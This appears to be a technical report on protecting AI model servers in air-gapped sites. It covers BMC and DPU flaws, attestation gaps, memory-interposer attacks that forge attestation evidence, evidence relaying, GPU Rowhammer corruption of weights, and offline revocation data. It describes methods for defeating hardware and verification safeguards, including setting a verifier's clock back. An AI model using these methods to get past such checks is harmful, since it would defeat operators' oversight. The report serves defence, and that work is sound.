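Confidential VMs offer a second barrier. The hardware that should stop Argus from reading a confidential VM should also stop a compromised DPU from altering weights inside it, and a GPU in confidential mode blocks direct transfers from network cards. This is an inference from the design, since the CNN story doesn't report whether Eclypsium tested its attack on a system with these features.

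### What NVIDIA found in its own supply chain

The attacker in the demonstration first had to reach a DPU or BMC, and research on BMCs suggests that this is often easy.

NVIDIA's offensive security team examined AMI's BMC firmware, which many server makers use, and first presented its findings in 2023. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. One flaw could let an attacker take control without logging in, and the firmware lacked standard defences that make such flaws harder to exploit.

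The team also used the BMC's remote console to get a command line on the host's operating system without any of the host's passwords. Secure Boot was already off on that machine, but the team confirmed that it could disable Secure Boot through the BMC's access to the host's firmware flash. A password on the firmware's setup menu does not prevent this, because it only blocks changes made through the menu. AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated the repairs with its customers.

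In June 2025 CISA added its first BMC flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let attackers bypass the login on AMI's MegaRAC firmware.

### Controllers on the public internet

In July 2026 researchers at the security company Lava counted 36,872 BMCs that were reachable from the public internet. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 24,650 of them, about two-thirds, would give anyone a value derived from an account's password without requiring a login. The cause is a known weakness in IPMI, an older standard for managing servers remotely. An attacker can test guesses against that value on another machine, so the BMC records no failed logins.

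Lava judged that public word lists or guesses based on factory formats would reveal the passwords behind about a third of the captured values. Supermicro, which made most of the controllers in the data, gives each new server a different password of ten capital letters. That allows about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) passwords, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. At the same speed, trying every 14-letter password would take 26⁴ times as long, or about 52 years. Supermicro told Lava it would review its default passwords for future hardware, and repeated its advice to change them during setup.

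One exposed login page displayed a ransom note, so somebody had been able to change the page. Nobody has confirmed whether the intruder encrypted any data.

Moore, whose talk on BMCs is mentioned above, found similar exposure in August 2026. Network World reports that about 51,000 devices answered his internet scan and that 23,000 to 25,000 of them gave out a crackable password hash. The two scans' totals differ, but their counts of leaking controllers are close.

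### Controllers inside a network

An air gap puts all of those controllers beyond an outsider's reach, so the figures for internal networks are more relevant to a classified enclave than the internet figures. Moore's team confirmed 123 vulnerabilities and grouped them into 35 draft advisories covering eight vendors. Before this work, an attacker could enter about 12 per cent of BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password. With the newly found flaws, that share rose to about a third, and the share on the internet rose from about 8 to 21 per cent. Both shares rose because the team discovered flaws that the controllers already had.

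runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists the affected implementations as OpenBMC, Supermicro IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C HDM and Fujitsu. OpenBMC matters most for AI servers because it is shared open-source code. Network World names NVIDIA's BlueField, Supermicro's newest generation, Intel and Google among its users, and describes a flaw that let an attacker log in as any user. A flaw in shared code can reach all of them, although each company may have changed the part in question.

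The internal figures come from customers of runZero, Moore's company, which sells network scanning. Nobody has published a comparable survey of classified enclaves, where administrators may control access more strictly but updates take longer to arrive. If a site buys 200 identical servers and runs the same firmware with the same settings on all of them, almost none or almost all will be vulnerable, rather than a third.

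Inside an isolated network, the intruder would be an insider or malware that crossed in a controlled transfer. Either could use a BMC that is reachable from the ordinary network. A BMC can become reachable by accident, because many servers let it share a network port with the host. If its settings reset, it can request an address on whatever network the port is connected to. This exposes it to every workstation on the network in an enclave, or to strangers if the port is connected to the internet.

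### What attestation would reveal

Attestation detects changes to the things it measures, and an intruder can misuse a BMC without changing any of them.

| What the intruder does | Does attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Rewrites a BMC's or DPU's firmware in flash | Yes, at the next measurement, if separate hardware measures that flash |
| Turns off the host's Secure Boot through the BMC | Yes, after the next start, if the verifier checks PCR 7 |
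| Logs in to the BMC with a stolen or guessed password | No |
| Exploits a flaw in approved firmware and stays in working memory | No |
| Alters weights in memory through a DPU | No |

The DPU bootkit is harder to classify. A BlueField DPU can sign evidence about its own firmware, but that evidence would expose the bootkit only if the DPU measures the replaced code before running it. If the bootkit starts from a stage that nothing measures, the evidence will still match the expected values.

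Attestation can show which servers still run firmware with a known flaw, but it can't show that somebody exploited the flaw. Supermicro (2024) disclosed CVE-2024-36435, a critical flaw in the web server of its BMC firmware that a member of NVIDIA's team had reported. A BMC running the flawed version would produce genuine evidence that matched its reference values, and the verifier would pass it until the owner removed that version from the approved list.

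A verifier can also check for settings that make tampering easier. The boot options for IOMMU passthrough mode change PCR 8, so a verifier that has an expected value for that register can reject a server that boots with them. The BIOS also has an IOMMU setting, and changing it should change PCR 1 if the firmware measures that setting.

Attestation does not detect the use of a stolen password, so operators need other ways to spot it. NVIDIA advises them to log BMC events and watch for changes in firmware, settings and login behaviour. For example, a login at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address deserves attention even when every measurement matches.

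### Closing the routes in

BMCs and DPU management ports should be on a separate network that only a few administrators' machines can reach. Giving each BMC a dedicated port avoids accidental exposure through a shared one. The switches on that network should also block traffic between controllers, because a compromised controller could attack its neighbours and controllers rarely need to communicate with each other.

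An intruder can reach a BMC through its host even when the management network is separate. Many BMCs accept commands from their host without a password, over an internal connection called KCS. An intruder with full control of the host can use KCS to take over the BMC, and from there reach the management network. runZero argues more generally that mutual trust between host and BMC undermines network segmentation. Network World recommends disabling KCS where it isn't needed. Operators should also give every BMC its own password and use Redfish instead of IPMI where possible. They should block IPMI at the network firewall as well as disable it in the BMC's settings, since a reset could turn it back on.

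Operators can run Argus with BlueField in its "Zero Trust" configuration, as NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes. Despite its name, this configuration restricts only what the host may do to the DPU, so the IOMMU has to limit the DPU's access to the host.

Patching fixes flaws that none of these measures can remove. runZero advises a formal patching process for every BMC vendor on site. Binarly twice bypassed Supermicro's fixes, so an operator should keep checking for new advisories after installing a patch. The owner also has to remove the flawed version from the approved list, or a server will still pass attestation if an intruder reinstalls that version.

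## Physical tampering, forged evidence and relayed evidence

Attestation works only if the keys that sign the evidence stay inside the chips. In 2025 researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract such a key from a fully updated server, then forged evidence with the key. An attacker without a stolen key may still be able to present genuine evidence from a healthy machine as evidence from their own.

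### How encrypted memory leaked its secrets

A processor with a trusted execution environment encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory modules, so a probe on the wires between them picks up only ciphertext. But the encryption on current server processors is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext as long as the encryption key stays the same.

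An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without breaking the cipher. If a program writes only 0 or 1 to a certain address, an observer who learns which ciphertext stands for which can then read everything the program writes there. This is impractical for long random values, because there are too many to list. But cryptographic software often handles a long secret key in small pieces, and a four-bit piece has only 16 possible values, so the observer needs a dictionary of just 16 entries.

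SGX, Intel's older kind of trusted execution environment, protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. On PCs, its encryption avoided this weakness by changing the ciphertext at every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel dropped this method from the server version to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

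All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker has to open the server to install it.

| Attack | Memory | Processors | Equipment cost | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | Under $1,000 | Defeated SGX attestation by reading ciphertext |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | Under €50 | Read and wrote memory that SGX protects |
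| TEE.fail | DDR5 | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX evidence, and took keys from an AMD confidential VM |

The table lists the Intel processors named in Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). The cost of WireTap comes from SecurityWeek. The €50 figure comes from KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works. KU Leuven also says that Intel and AMD had both issued software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but that the underlying hardware was still exposed. Before TEE.fail, a published estimate put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000.

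WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it by making two addresses refer to the same memory location.

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. On Intel servers, SGX and TDX evidence both depend on one key per machine, which SGX protects. Chuang and colleagues extracted that key from a server that Intel's system still rated "UpToDate", its best status. They also needed control of the server's operating-system kernel. With the key, they could sign reports for software that ran without any protection. A verifier would find a certificate chain that leads to Intel, the right nonce, and measurements that the attacker had chosen to match the expected values.

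On AMD's Zen 5, the team extracted signing keys from an application running in a confidential VM. These processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from a hostile hypervisor, but not from a probe on the memory wires.

### An NVIDIA report from another computer

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside any protection. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they did not have to break a GPU.

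In the normal evidence chain, the CPU's quote ties the GPU's report to a particular virtual machine. Once the team could forge the quote, it no longer proved which machine the GPU was attached to. They tried the forgery on two applications built with dstack, a kit for running containers under TDX. One hosted notebooks for running code, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed as protected. An operator who did this with a real service could presumably read every prompt users sent. NVIDIA would have no certificate to revoke, since its hardware and keys had worked correctly.

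### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD treat these attacks as out of scope. Intel states in its notice that TEE.fail does not change its earlier position on physical attacks. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap and Battering RAM because it had said in 2021 that this encryption gives only limited protection against someone with physical access. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

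Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat these features should protect against. They are meant to keep a cloud provider from seeing its customers' data, and a cloud provider can open its own servers. The vendors' answer amounts to asking customers to trust the provider's building and staff, though not its software. That is reasonable for a company that rents from a large cloud, but poorly suited to anyone who accepts evidence from strangers' machines, as several cryptocurrency networks do.

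Intel's newer Xeons have an integrity mode that can detect the address manipulation used in Battering RAM, but it would probably not stop TEE.fail, which doesn't alter memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption itself with a processor update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The main change in 2026 was that Intel introduced Platform Ownership Endorsements, certificates in which an owner vouches for a machine by stating ownership of a particular processor. The memory encryption did not change.

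Guarding the building is also not always enough, because an attacker may be able to steal a key through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attacker first exploits a flaw in how the processor decrypts firmware to run code on the chip's built-in security processor. The attacker then exploits weak access controls to read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. That key changes with each firmware update, but an attacker who has the secret could presumably calculate the new one. If so, patching the server would not make its evidence trustworthy again, and the safe remedy would be to replace the processor.

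### Why a nonce does not stop a relay

Forging evidence takes a stolen key. Relaying it takes only a healthy machine that will answer.

1. The verifier sends a nonce to a server that an attacker controls.
2. That server forwards the nonce to a healthy server somewhere else.
3. The healthy server signs the nonce together with its own, perfectly good measurements.
4. The attacker's server returns this answer as its own.

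The nonce rules out an old answer, and this answer is new. Nothing in it shows which machine the verifier was talking to.

A key service can limit the harm if the healthy server generates a key pair and includes a hash of the public key in its signed evidence. The service then encrypts the model's key so that only the matching private key can recover it. The attacker can still relay the messages but can't read the reply. Sakurai notes that protocols that tie the evidence only to a nonce lack this defence.

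The defence fails if the attacker can also obtain the private key. Someone with a genuine server in a workshop can do that by putting an interposer on its memory, and the server's evidence will look the same as evidence from a guarded data centre. The verifier therefore needs to know where the machine is, or at least who looks after it, and standard attestation doesn't provide either piece of information.

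### Proof of Cloud: a second signature from the data centre

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the CPU's report with a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Its stronger version is for customers who rent an entire server.

1. At start-up, the server measures its hypervisor and a virtual TPM (a software TPM for guests) into PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
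2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement vouching for that key.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the key into its CPU report.
4. The verifier checks both reports and confirms that the hash matches. It follows the physical TPM's certificate to the provider, and compares the start-up measurements that appear in both reports.

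If an attacker submits a TPM quote from another server, the hash in step 4 doesn't match. The TPM's certificate identifies the machine, which the measurements alone can't do because two servers with the same software have the same register values.

Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that an accepted pair of reports must come from one physical machine, and they built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX. The delay is modest, at about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one, according to their figures cited by Sakurai.

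The proof assumes that the provider keeps its site secure, issues certificates honestly and receives unaltered hardware. The team argues that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue from attacking its own machines than it could gain. In the simpler version, where the provider also runs the virtual TPM, the customer must trust the provider more. Like any start-up measurement, the scheme's record of the host can be out of date.

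The proof also assumes an attacker who controls software but has no physical access, so it does not cover someone who has extracted a key from their own processor. That person might rent a healthy cloud server, collect its TPM quote, and write the matching hash and measurements into a forged CPU report. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has published a test of it. A verifier could prevent this attack by checking that the processor and the TPM belong to the same server, which requires a list of processors.

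### TEE Anchor: a certificate for each processor

Sakurai's design starts from such a list. Every server processor with a trusted execution environment has a unique chip ID, which appears either in its evidence or in the vendor's certificates. When an organisation installs a server, it reads the chip ID and signs a certificate for it. A verifier first performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the chip ID in the evidence matches one that the organisation has certified.

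This works even against an attacker with a stolen key. The vendor's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, so evidence forged with a key from a workshop machine carries that machine's ID. The organisation can also revoke a server's certificate without waiting for the vendor.

The check added about 5.2 milliseconds to TDX attestation and 5.5 to SGX attestation in tests of at least 200 runs each. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm, though the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware existed. Intel's ownership endorsements work similarly but cover only Intel's processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group, keeps a public register of chips and their locations. Its members vote on each addition and may inspect the machine in person, which suits parties who don't trust each other but is more than a single organisation needs.

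Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines through poor site security or a compromised supply chain. The certificate shows that the organisation has accepted responsibility for a processor, but not that the building is secure.

### Inside a guarded facility

A classified enclave already has guards, controlled entry and a list of its equipment. Adding chip IDs to that list takes little effort, and evidence stolen or borrowed from a machine outside the enclave will then fail verification.

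A list of approved chips does not stop a relay between two of the site's own servers, because both servers' chips are on the list. The verifier has to know which chip belongs in which server, as in Google's per-machine policy. The list should also match GPUs to servers, so that nobody can pass off a report from another server's GPU.

A cleared insider is harder to stop. A technician who fits an interposer does not change the processor, so its chip ID still matches. Once the technician has the key, they can remove the interposer and the key will still work. If the interposer is in place for one hour and the site inspects each server at a random time once every 30 days, the chance that an inspection finds it is 1 in 720. A tamper-evident seal is more useful than frequent inspection because it shows afterwards that someone opened the case, provided that somebody checks the seal and controls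 the supply of new ones.

Requiring two people for any work inside a server case also helps. So does denying administrator accounts to hardware repair staff, since TEE.fail needed control of the kernel as well as access to the memory. This separation is weaker if a technician can boot the server from their own disk.

An attacker can also defeat the chip list by intercepting a delivery, opening the server to extract its key, and sending it on. The site then certifies a chip whose key the attacker already has. Sakurai suggests resetting the processor's attestation data at installation, for which Intel provides a factory reset. Rezabek and colleagues describe one of Intel's chip identifiers as resettable, so the site should record it after the reset. A reset does not remove an interposer that the attacker left in place. To find one, staff have to look inside the server and compare it with photographs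 or a known good unit.

An air-gapped network gives an outsider no connection over which to present forged evidence, so a stolen attestation key is of little use to them. But an insider or malware already on the network could use it to obtain a model's decryption key for an unprotected machine.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker can also corrupt memory without opening the case. Rowhammer is an electrical weakness in memory chips whereby a program that reads one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits. A University of Toronto group has shown it on NVIDIA GPUs in three papers.

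| Paper | GPUs with flipped bits | GPUs without |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 (GDDR6) | A100 (HBM2e), RTX 3080 (GDDR6) |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 (GDDR6) | Tested no others |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 (GDDR6) | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 Mobile and newer workstation cards (GDDR6), RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), A30 (HBM2) |

The vulnerable cards are all workstation models from the Ampere generation. The GPUs in large AI servers use a different type of memory, HBM, and none of the three papers reports a bit flip in it. But the only HBM cards tested were the A100 and A30, which are several years old. Operators who run models on workstation cards, as a small field installation might, have more reason to worry.

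*GPUHammer* (2025) found only eight bit flips on the A6000, but they were enough to damage a model because a single flip can greatly change a weight. In 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit changes a weight of 0.5 to 32,768.

Boot measurements stay the same because the server made them before the bit flipped. They are hashes of firmware, start-up code and perhaps the weights file, none of which has changed. The altered weight exists only in GPU memory, which nothing hashes again.

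In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) aimed the flips at the GPU's page tables, which determine which memory each program may access. An ordinary program on the GPU could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. They copied a language model's weights, and they cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 per cent to zero by altering a single branch in one of NVIDIA's GPU libraries. They also gained full control of the host with the IOMMU switched on, because the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some memory that the GPU's driver uses, and the driver trusted the data there. Enforcing the IOMMU's limits, which stopped the Rowhammer attacks that Schneier described, is therefore not a complete defence.

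Those attacks needed error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so the GPU can repair errors, and NVIDIA recommends it against Rowhammer. Some owners leave it off because it takes up about 6 per cent of memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10 per cent. On these cards, ECC can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Three flips in a block may go undetected or cause the GPU to "correct" the wrong bit.

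Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, overcame ECC by producing far more bit flips, between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte with ECC off. The A6000 was the only GPU they could test with ECC on. They caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on it, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until the GPU was reset. They also found one error that ECC missed, and used it to take control of the host with the IOMMU on. Finding a suitable spot in memory took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

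NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), an advisory for a research computing network, notes that ECC had stopped the two earlier attacks, so it is still worth having. Administrators can also watch the GPU's error counts, since a sudden rise may indicate a Rowhammer attack. Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and that errors ECC misses don't appear at all.

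All three attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU. A server that runs one approved model and nothing else gives an intruder few chances to do that. On a GPU that several teams share, any user could try, and a site with vulnerable cards should keep its most sensitive models off them.

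## Verifying machines with no outside connection

A site can keep its own list of approved chips, but its verifier also needs data that only the vendors can sign. Most verifiers download this data during each check. On an air-gapped network the download fails, and a properly configured verifier then approves no machines. Someone therefore has to bring the data in beforehand.

### Five kinds of vendor data

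Staff can carry all five kinds across an air gap as ordinary files, but some stay valid for decades and others for a day. The lifetimes in the table come from AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) and from a sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*.

| Data | Use | How quickly it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Root and intermediate certificates | Anchor every certificate chain | AMD's last 25 years |
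| Per-chip certificates | Link a signing key to one processor | AMD's last seven years, but each change of firmware security version needs a new one |
| Reference values | Supply the approved measurements | No fixed rate, but each new firmware or driver version needs its own |
| Revocation data | Identifies certificates that the vendor has withdrawn | NVIDIA's sample reply was valid for 24 hours |
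| Security-version data | Shows which firmware versions have the latest fixes | Expires on a signed date, and goes out of date with each new fix |

A site needs reference values only for the versions it runs. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes how to get them from NVIDIA's public service, which lists one signed manifest (RIM) for each product and version. The service does not specify how long a site can rely on a copy, so each site has to decide.

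Revocation data comes in two forms. A certificate revocation list (CRL) lists all the certificates an issuer has withdrawn, so one file serves many chips. An OCSP reply covers only the certificates in the request. NVIDIA also uses revocation to withdraw software. According to its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked status on a manifest's certificate means the driver or VBIOS version is no longer usable. A site with old revocation data may therefore keep approving a driver that NVIDIA has withdrawn.

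### NVIDIA's three routes

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* compares three ways to verify a GPU.

| Route | Where the comparison takes place | NVIDIA's rating of its network dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Remote service | NVIDIA's servers | High |
| Local verifier | The customer's machine | Medium |
| Trust Outpost | The customer's site | None |

An air gap rules out remote verification. NVIDIA recommends local verification for air-gapped environments and promises "zero network dependencies after initial setup", which is hard to reconcile with its own "Medium" rating. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a design that uses the company's online RIM and OCSP services.

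The current software depends less on the network than that, but it still needs one to check revocation. The newest release in NVIDIA's archive is version 1.2.0 of its Attestation SDK, from March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide*, this version can read manifests from a folder on disk, but it checks revocation by sending OCSP requests to a web address. The operator can change the address, but the guide describes no way to read the replies from a file. With the default settings and no network, the revocation request times out. In Intel's own attestation service, an optional local NVIDIA verifier also gets its manifests and revocation status online (Intel, 2026).

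The promise of zero dependencies therefore holds only if the site runs its own OCSP responder. This is difficult because NVIDIA signs every reply, so a local responder can only repeat replies saved earlier. The sample reply, from September 2024, expired 24 hours after NVIDIA issued it. If the site's review takes two days, a reply with that lifetime will have expired a day before it arrives. The SDK can also store replies, but only until they expire, according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*.

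Nonces can also prevent a verifier from using saved OCSP replies. A verifier can put a nonce, a number it has just chosen, in its OCSP request, and a reply saved earlier cannot contain that number. Intel's published sample verdict for a GPU records that the nonce in the reply matched, and the *Configuration Guide* lists no option for accepting a reply without one.

Operators can also end up relying on the remote service by accident. NVIDIA notes that Trustee, the package that releases model keys in its reference architecture, sends GPU evidence to it by default. The sample program in the *Configuration Guide* creates a manifest store on disk but never passes it to the object that runs the attestation, so a program copied from it may still use the remote service. A later example in NVIDIA's *User Guide* does pass the store to the verifier. The simplest test is to run attestation with the network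 unplugged before the server goes to the isolated site.

NVIDIA intends Trust Outpost for such sites. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, it stores RIM and OCSP data on the customer's premises, and customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get Trust Outpost. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* adds that the operator must configure it with a login key for NVIDIA's attestation services. The "None" in the table may therefore apply to the servers that query Trust Outpost, not to Trust Outpost itself. Before signing the agreement, a buyer should ask how an installation with no connection receives new revocation data, how long that data stays valid, and whether the verifier accepts it without a fresh nonce.

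A site can carry the evidence out instead of carrying the vendor's data in. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its command-line tool explains that the tool can save a GPU's evidence to a file for checking elsewhere. If the nonce takes two days to come in and the evidence takes two days to go out, the outside verifier can be sure only that the signature is less than about four days old. The verdict takes two more days to get back. This could work for accepting a new server, but not for releasing a key to one that has just restarted. The file also contains the GPU's identity and software versions, which a classified site may not want to release.

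### AMD's certificates and Intel's cache

AMD and Intel document offline verification more fully. On an AMD server, the attestation key depends on both the chip and its firmware's security version, so the verifier needs a certificate for that exact combination. *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification*, a manual from the confidential-computing software vendor Anjuna, gives the steps for provisioning one.

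1. On the isolated server, an administrator generates a small file that identifies the certificates it needs.
2. Staff carry the file to a connected machine, which downloads the certificates from AMD.
3. They carry the certificates back and install them, and the software checks the chain against AMD's root key.

The server then sends its certificates along with its evidence. The revocation list goes to the verifier instead, because the verifier does the checking. In Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, the verifier refuses an imported list if AMD's root key did not sign it, if its serial number is lower than the stored list's, or if it has expired. Attestation fails if the verifier has no current list.

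The file in step 1 has to leave the site, and the request gives AMD the chip's identity and firmware versions. An owner who prefers not to have those requests linked to a classified enclave can make them before installing the server there. Requests made in advance may also cover later updates, because AMD lets customers fetch certificates for firmware it has not yet released. Its Milan and Genoa processors have four firmware version numbers, so covering the current and next value of each takes 2⁴, or 16, certificates per processor. The same specification lists an error for any version number above the latest, which seems to contradict the offer, so staff should try a request before relying on it.

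Intel's equivalent is a caching service that runs at the customer's site. According to Intel's *Cache Management Flows*, its contents include the processors' certificates, two revocation lists and the security-version data, which Intel calls TCB information. In the OFFLINE mode described in Intel's *Cache Fill Modes*, the cache never contacts Intel. Each new server registers with the cache, and an administrator exports the waiting requests to a file. A connected machine uses the file to collect the data from Intel, and the administrator imports the result into the cache. Intel's *PCCS Admin Tool* documents the export and import tool, and its *PCS Client Tool* documents the tool for the connected machine.

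The mode needs checking because the cache also has a LAZY mode, which fetches data only when a server first requests it. This mode works in a connected test laboratory but fails after the move to an isolated site.

For an AI server with an Intel or AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs, all this covers only the processor's evidence. Verifying the GPUs' evidence still requires one of NVIDIA's routes.

### How long a revoked key stays trusted

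Suppose a site downloads revocation data every 30 days and reviews it for two days before import. If a vendor revokes a key just after one download, the next download is 30 days away, and its contents reach the verifier two days later. The site has trusted the revoked key for 32 days. If the vendor revokes it just before a download, the delay is only the two days of review. With R days between downloads and a review of L days,

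longest delay = R + L
average delay = R/2 + L

The average assumes that the vendor is equally likely to revoke a key at any time.

| Days between downloads | Days of review | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 17 days | 32 days |
| 7 | 2 | 5.5 days | 9 days |
| 7 | 1 | 4.5 days | 8 days |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 days | 3 days |

More frequent downloads can't make the delay shorter than the review. These figures are also measured from the day of revocation, when the thief may already have had the key for months.

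The verifier needs a rule for data that has grown old. A strict age limit stops work, and a loose one lets revoked keys through. On the 30-day schedule, the data is two days old when the verifier receives it and 32 days old when its replacement arrives. For an age limit of A days, between L and R + L, the share of the time in which the verifier has no acceptable data is

(R + L − A) / R

With a limit of 14 days, that is 18/30, or 60 per cent.

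| Age limit | Time without acceptable data | Longest that a revoked key passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | All of it | Nothing passes |
| 14 days | 60% | 14 days |
| 30 days | 7% | 30 days |
| 32 days | None, unless an import is late | 32 days |
| 62 days | None, even if one import fails | 32 days, or 62 if an import fails |

Operators could easily end up in the first row's situation, because 24 hours is the default limit in Anjuna's product. Anjuna advises customers with isolated machines either to turn the limit off and rely on the expiry date that AMD signs into each list, or to import lists within a limit they choose. Even with the limit off, the 30-day schedule works only if AMD's date is at least 32 days after the download, so staff should check that date in every list and plan the next import around it.

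NVIDIA's acceptance tests are strict, so a server gets no key if the data has expired. Models that are already running are unaffected, but a server that restarts after the data expires cannot run its model until the next import. A power cut could leave every server at a field site without its model.

The site can reduce the risk of old data without waiting for a bundle. Staff outside can read the vendors' security notices every day and send a short message when the people inside need to remove a chip or firmware version from the approved list. The air gap also makes it hard for an outsider to use a stolen attestation key. A site with both protections can reasonably set a long age limit on data for servers it already knows and require fresh data before it accepts a new server.

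Anjuna's product also has an emergency override that suspends all revocation checking. If a site allows it, two people should have to approve each use, and the override should expire automatically after a few hours. Otherwise, one late import could leave the check off for months.

### Why expiry dates need a clock

According to Nexus, which makes identity software, an OCSP reply can contain three timestamps: when the status was known to be correct, when newer information will be available, and when the responder signed the reply. The signature prevents anyone from changing them. But the verifier also needs today's date, which no one signs, to tell whether the second date has passed.

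Suppose a revocation list expires on 1 June and the vendor revokes a stolen key on 5 June. On 10 July, an insider sets the verifier's clock back to 20 May. The old list appears current again, and evidence signed with the stolen key passes. An insider who sets the clock forward instead makes good data look expired, and so stops the site's work without touching a server.

A verifier can use a nonce to check that a server's attestation is fresh without knowing the date. It checks that the signed reply contains the nonce it sent, and uses a timer to limit how long it waits. This works because the server is on the same network and can sign on request. A vendor outside the air gap can't, so the site has to use dates to judge whether the vendor's data is current.

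Ordinary clock drift hardly matters. A crystal that runs 20 parts per million fast gains about 52 seconds in 30 days, and the limits are measured in days. AMD also dates its per-chip certificates one day early, so that a customer whose clock is slightly slow does not reject a new certificate. The main dangers are a dead battery that resets the clock and someone changing the time.

A site can defend against both. It can run its own time server, prevent the GPU servers' administrators from setting it, and compare it with a second clock. A satellite receiver can supply the time because the signal travels only inwards, although an attacker nearby can fake the signal. The verifier can also store the latest signed time it has received. If it has imported a list that AMD signed on 3 July but its clock shows 20 May, the clock is wrong, and the verifier should not run until somebody corrects it.

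The serial numbers on AMD's lists also help, because a verifier that rejects any number lower than the last one it accepted can't go back to an older list, whatever its clock shows. They don't protect against someone withholding the new list.

### Carrying the data in

The vendors sign nearly everything in the bundle, so a dishonest courier can't alter it undetected. The courier can still deliver an old bundle, leave out a file or hide malware among the files. The following procedure deals with all three.

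1. Inside, staff export an inventory of chips, firmware versions and drivers. A reviewer approves its release.
2. Outside, staff collect the matching files on a machine kept for this purpose. They need an account for NVIDIA's part, because NVIDIA announced that its services would require API keys from August 2025 and would slow down requests without one.
3. They check every signature and date, and discard any file that nobody asked for. They then list the hashes of the remaining files and sign the list with the site's own key.
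4. They scan the files for malware and write them to a disc that nobody can rewrite.
5. Inside, a separate import machine repeats the scan and the signature checks, using root certificates that the site already holds. It compares the files with the signed list and rejects revocation data older than the current set.
6. Staff try the new data on one healthy server, which should pass, and on a piece of altered evidence, which should fail. Only then does the verifier start to use it.
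7. They record who carried what, the hashes, each file's expiry date, and the day by which the next bundle has to arrive.

Step 5 depends on the root certificates, which are self-signed, so staff have to check their fingerprints against a copy from a second source when they first install them. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists the fingerprint beside the download link, which guards against a damaged file but not against an attacker who controls the website. A printed copy of the fingerprint from the vendor's representative would be a better check.

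If new reference values cause problems, staff can return to the previous set. They should never roll back revocation data, because an older list would restore trust in keys the vendor has since revoked.

### Who checks the verifier

Whoever controls the local verifier can approve a malicious build, just as the administrator of a key broker can. That person can also install a false root certificate or freeze the revocation list, and every later verdict will look normal. The administrators of the GPU servers should therefore not run the verifier. An outside company that owns the model cannot reach the machine, but it could sign the policy and have the verifier accept only versions with its signature. These would arrive with the other imported files.

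Vendors give little guidance on this. In the feature request *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a user asked NVIDIA to recommend refresh intervals and explain who should control the cache, so that nobody could exploit an outdated list.

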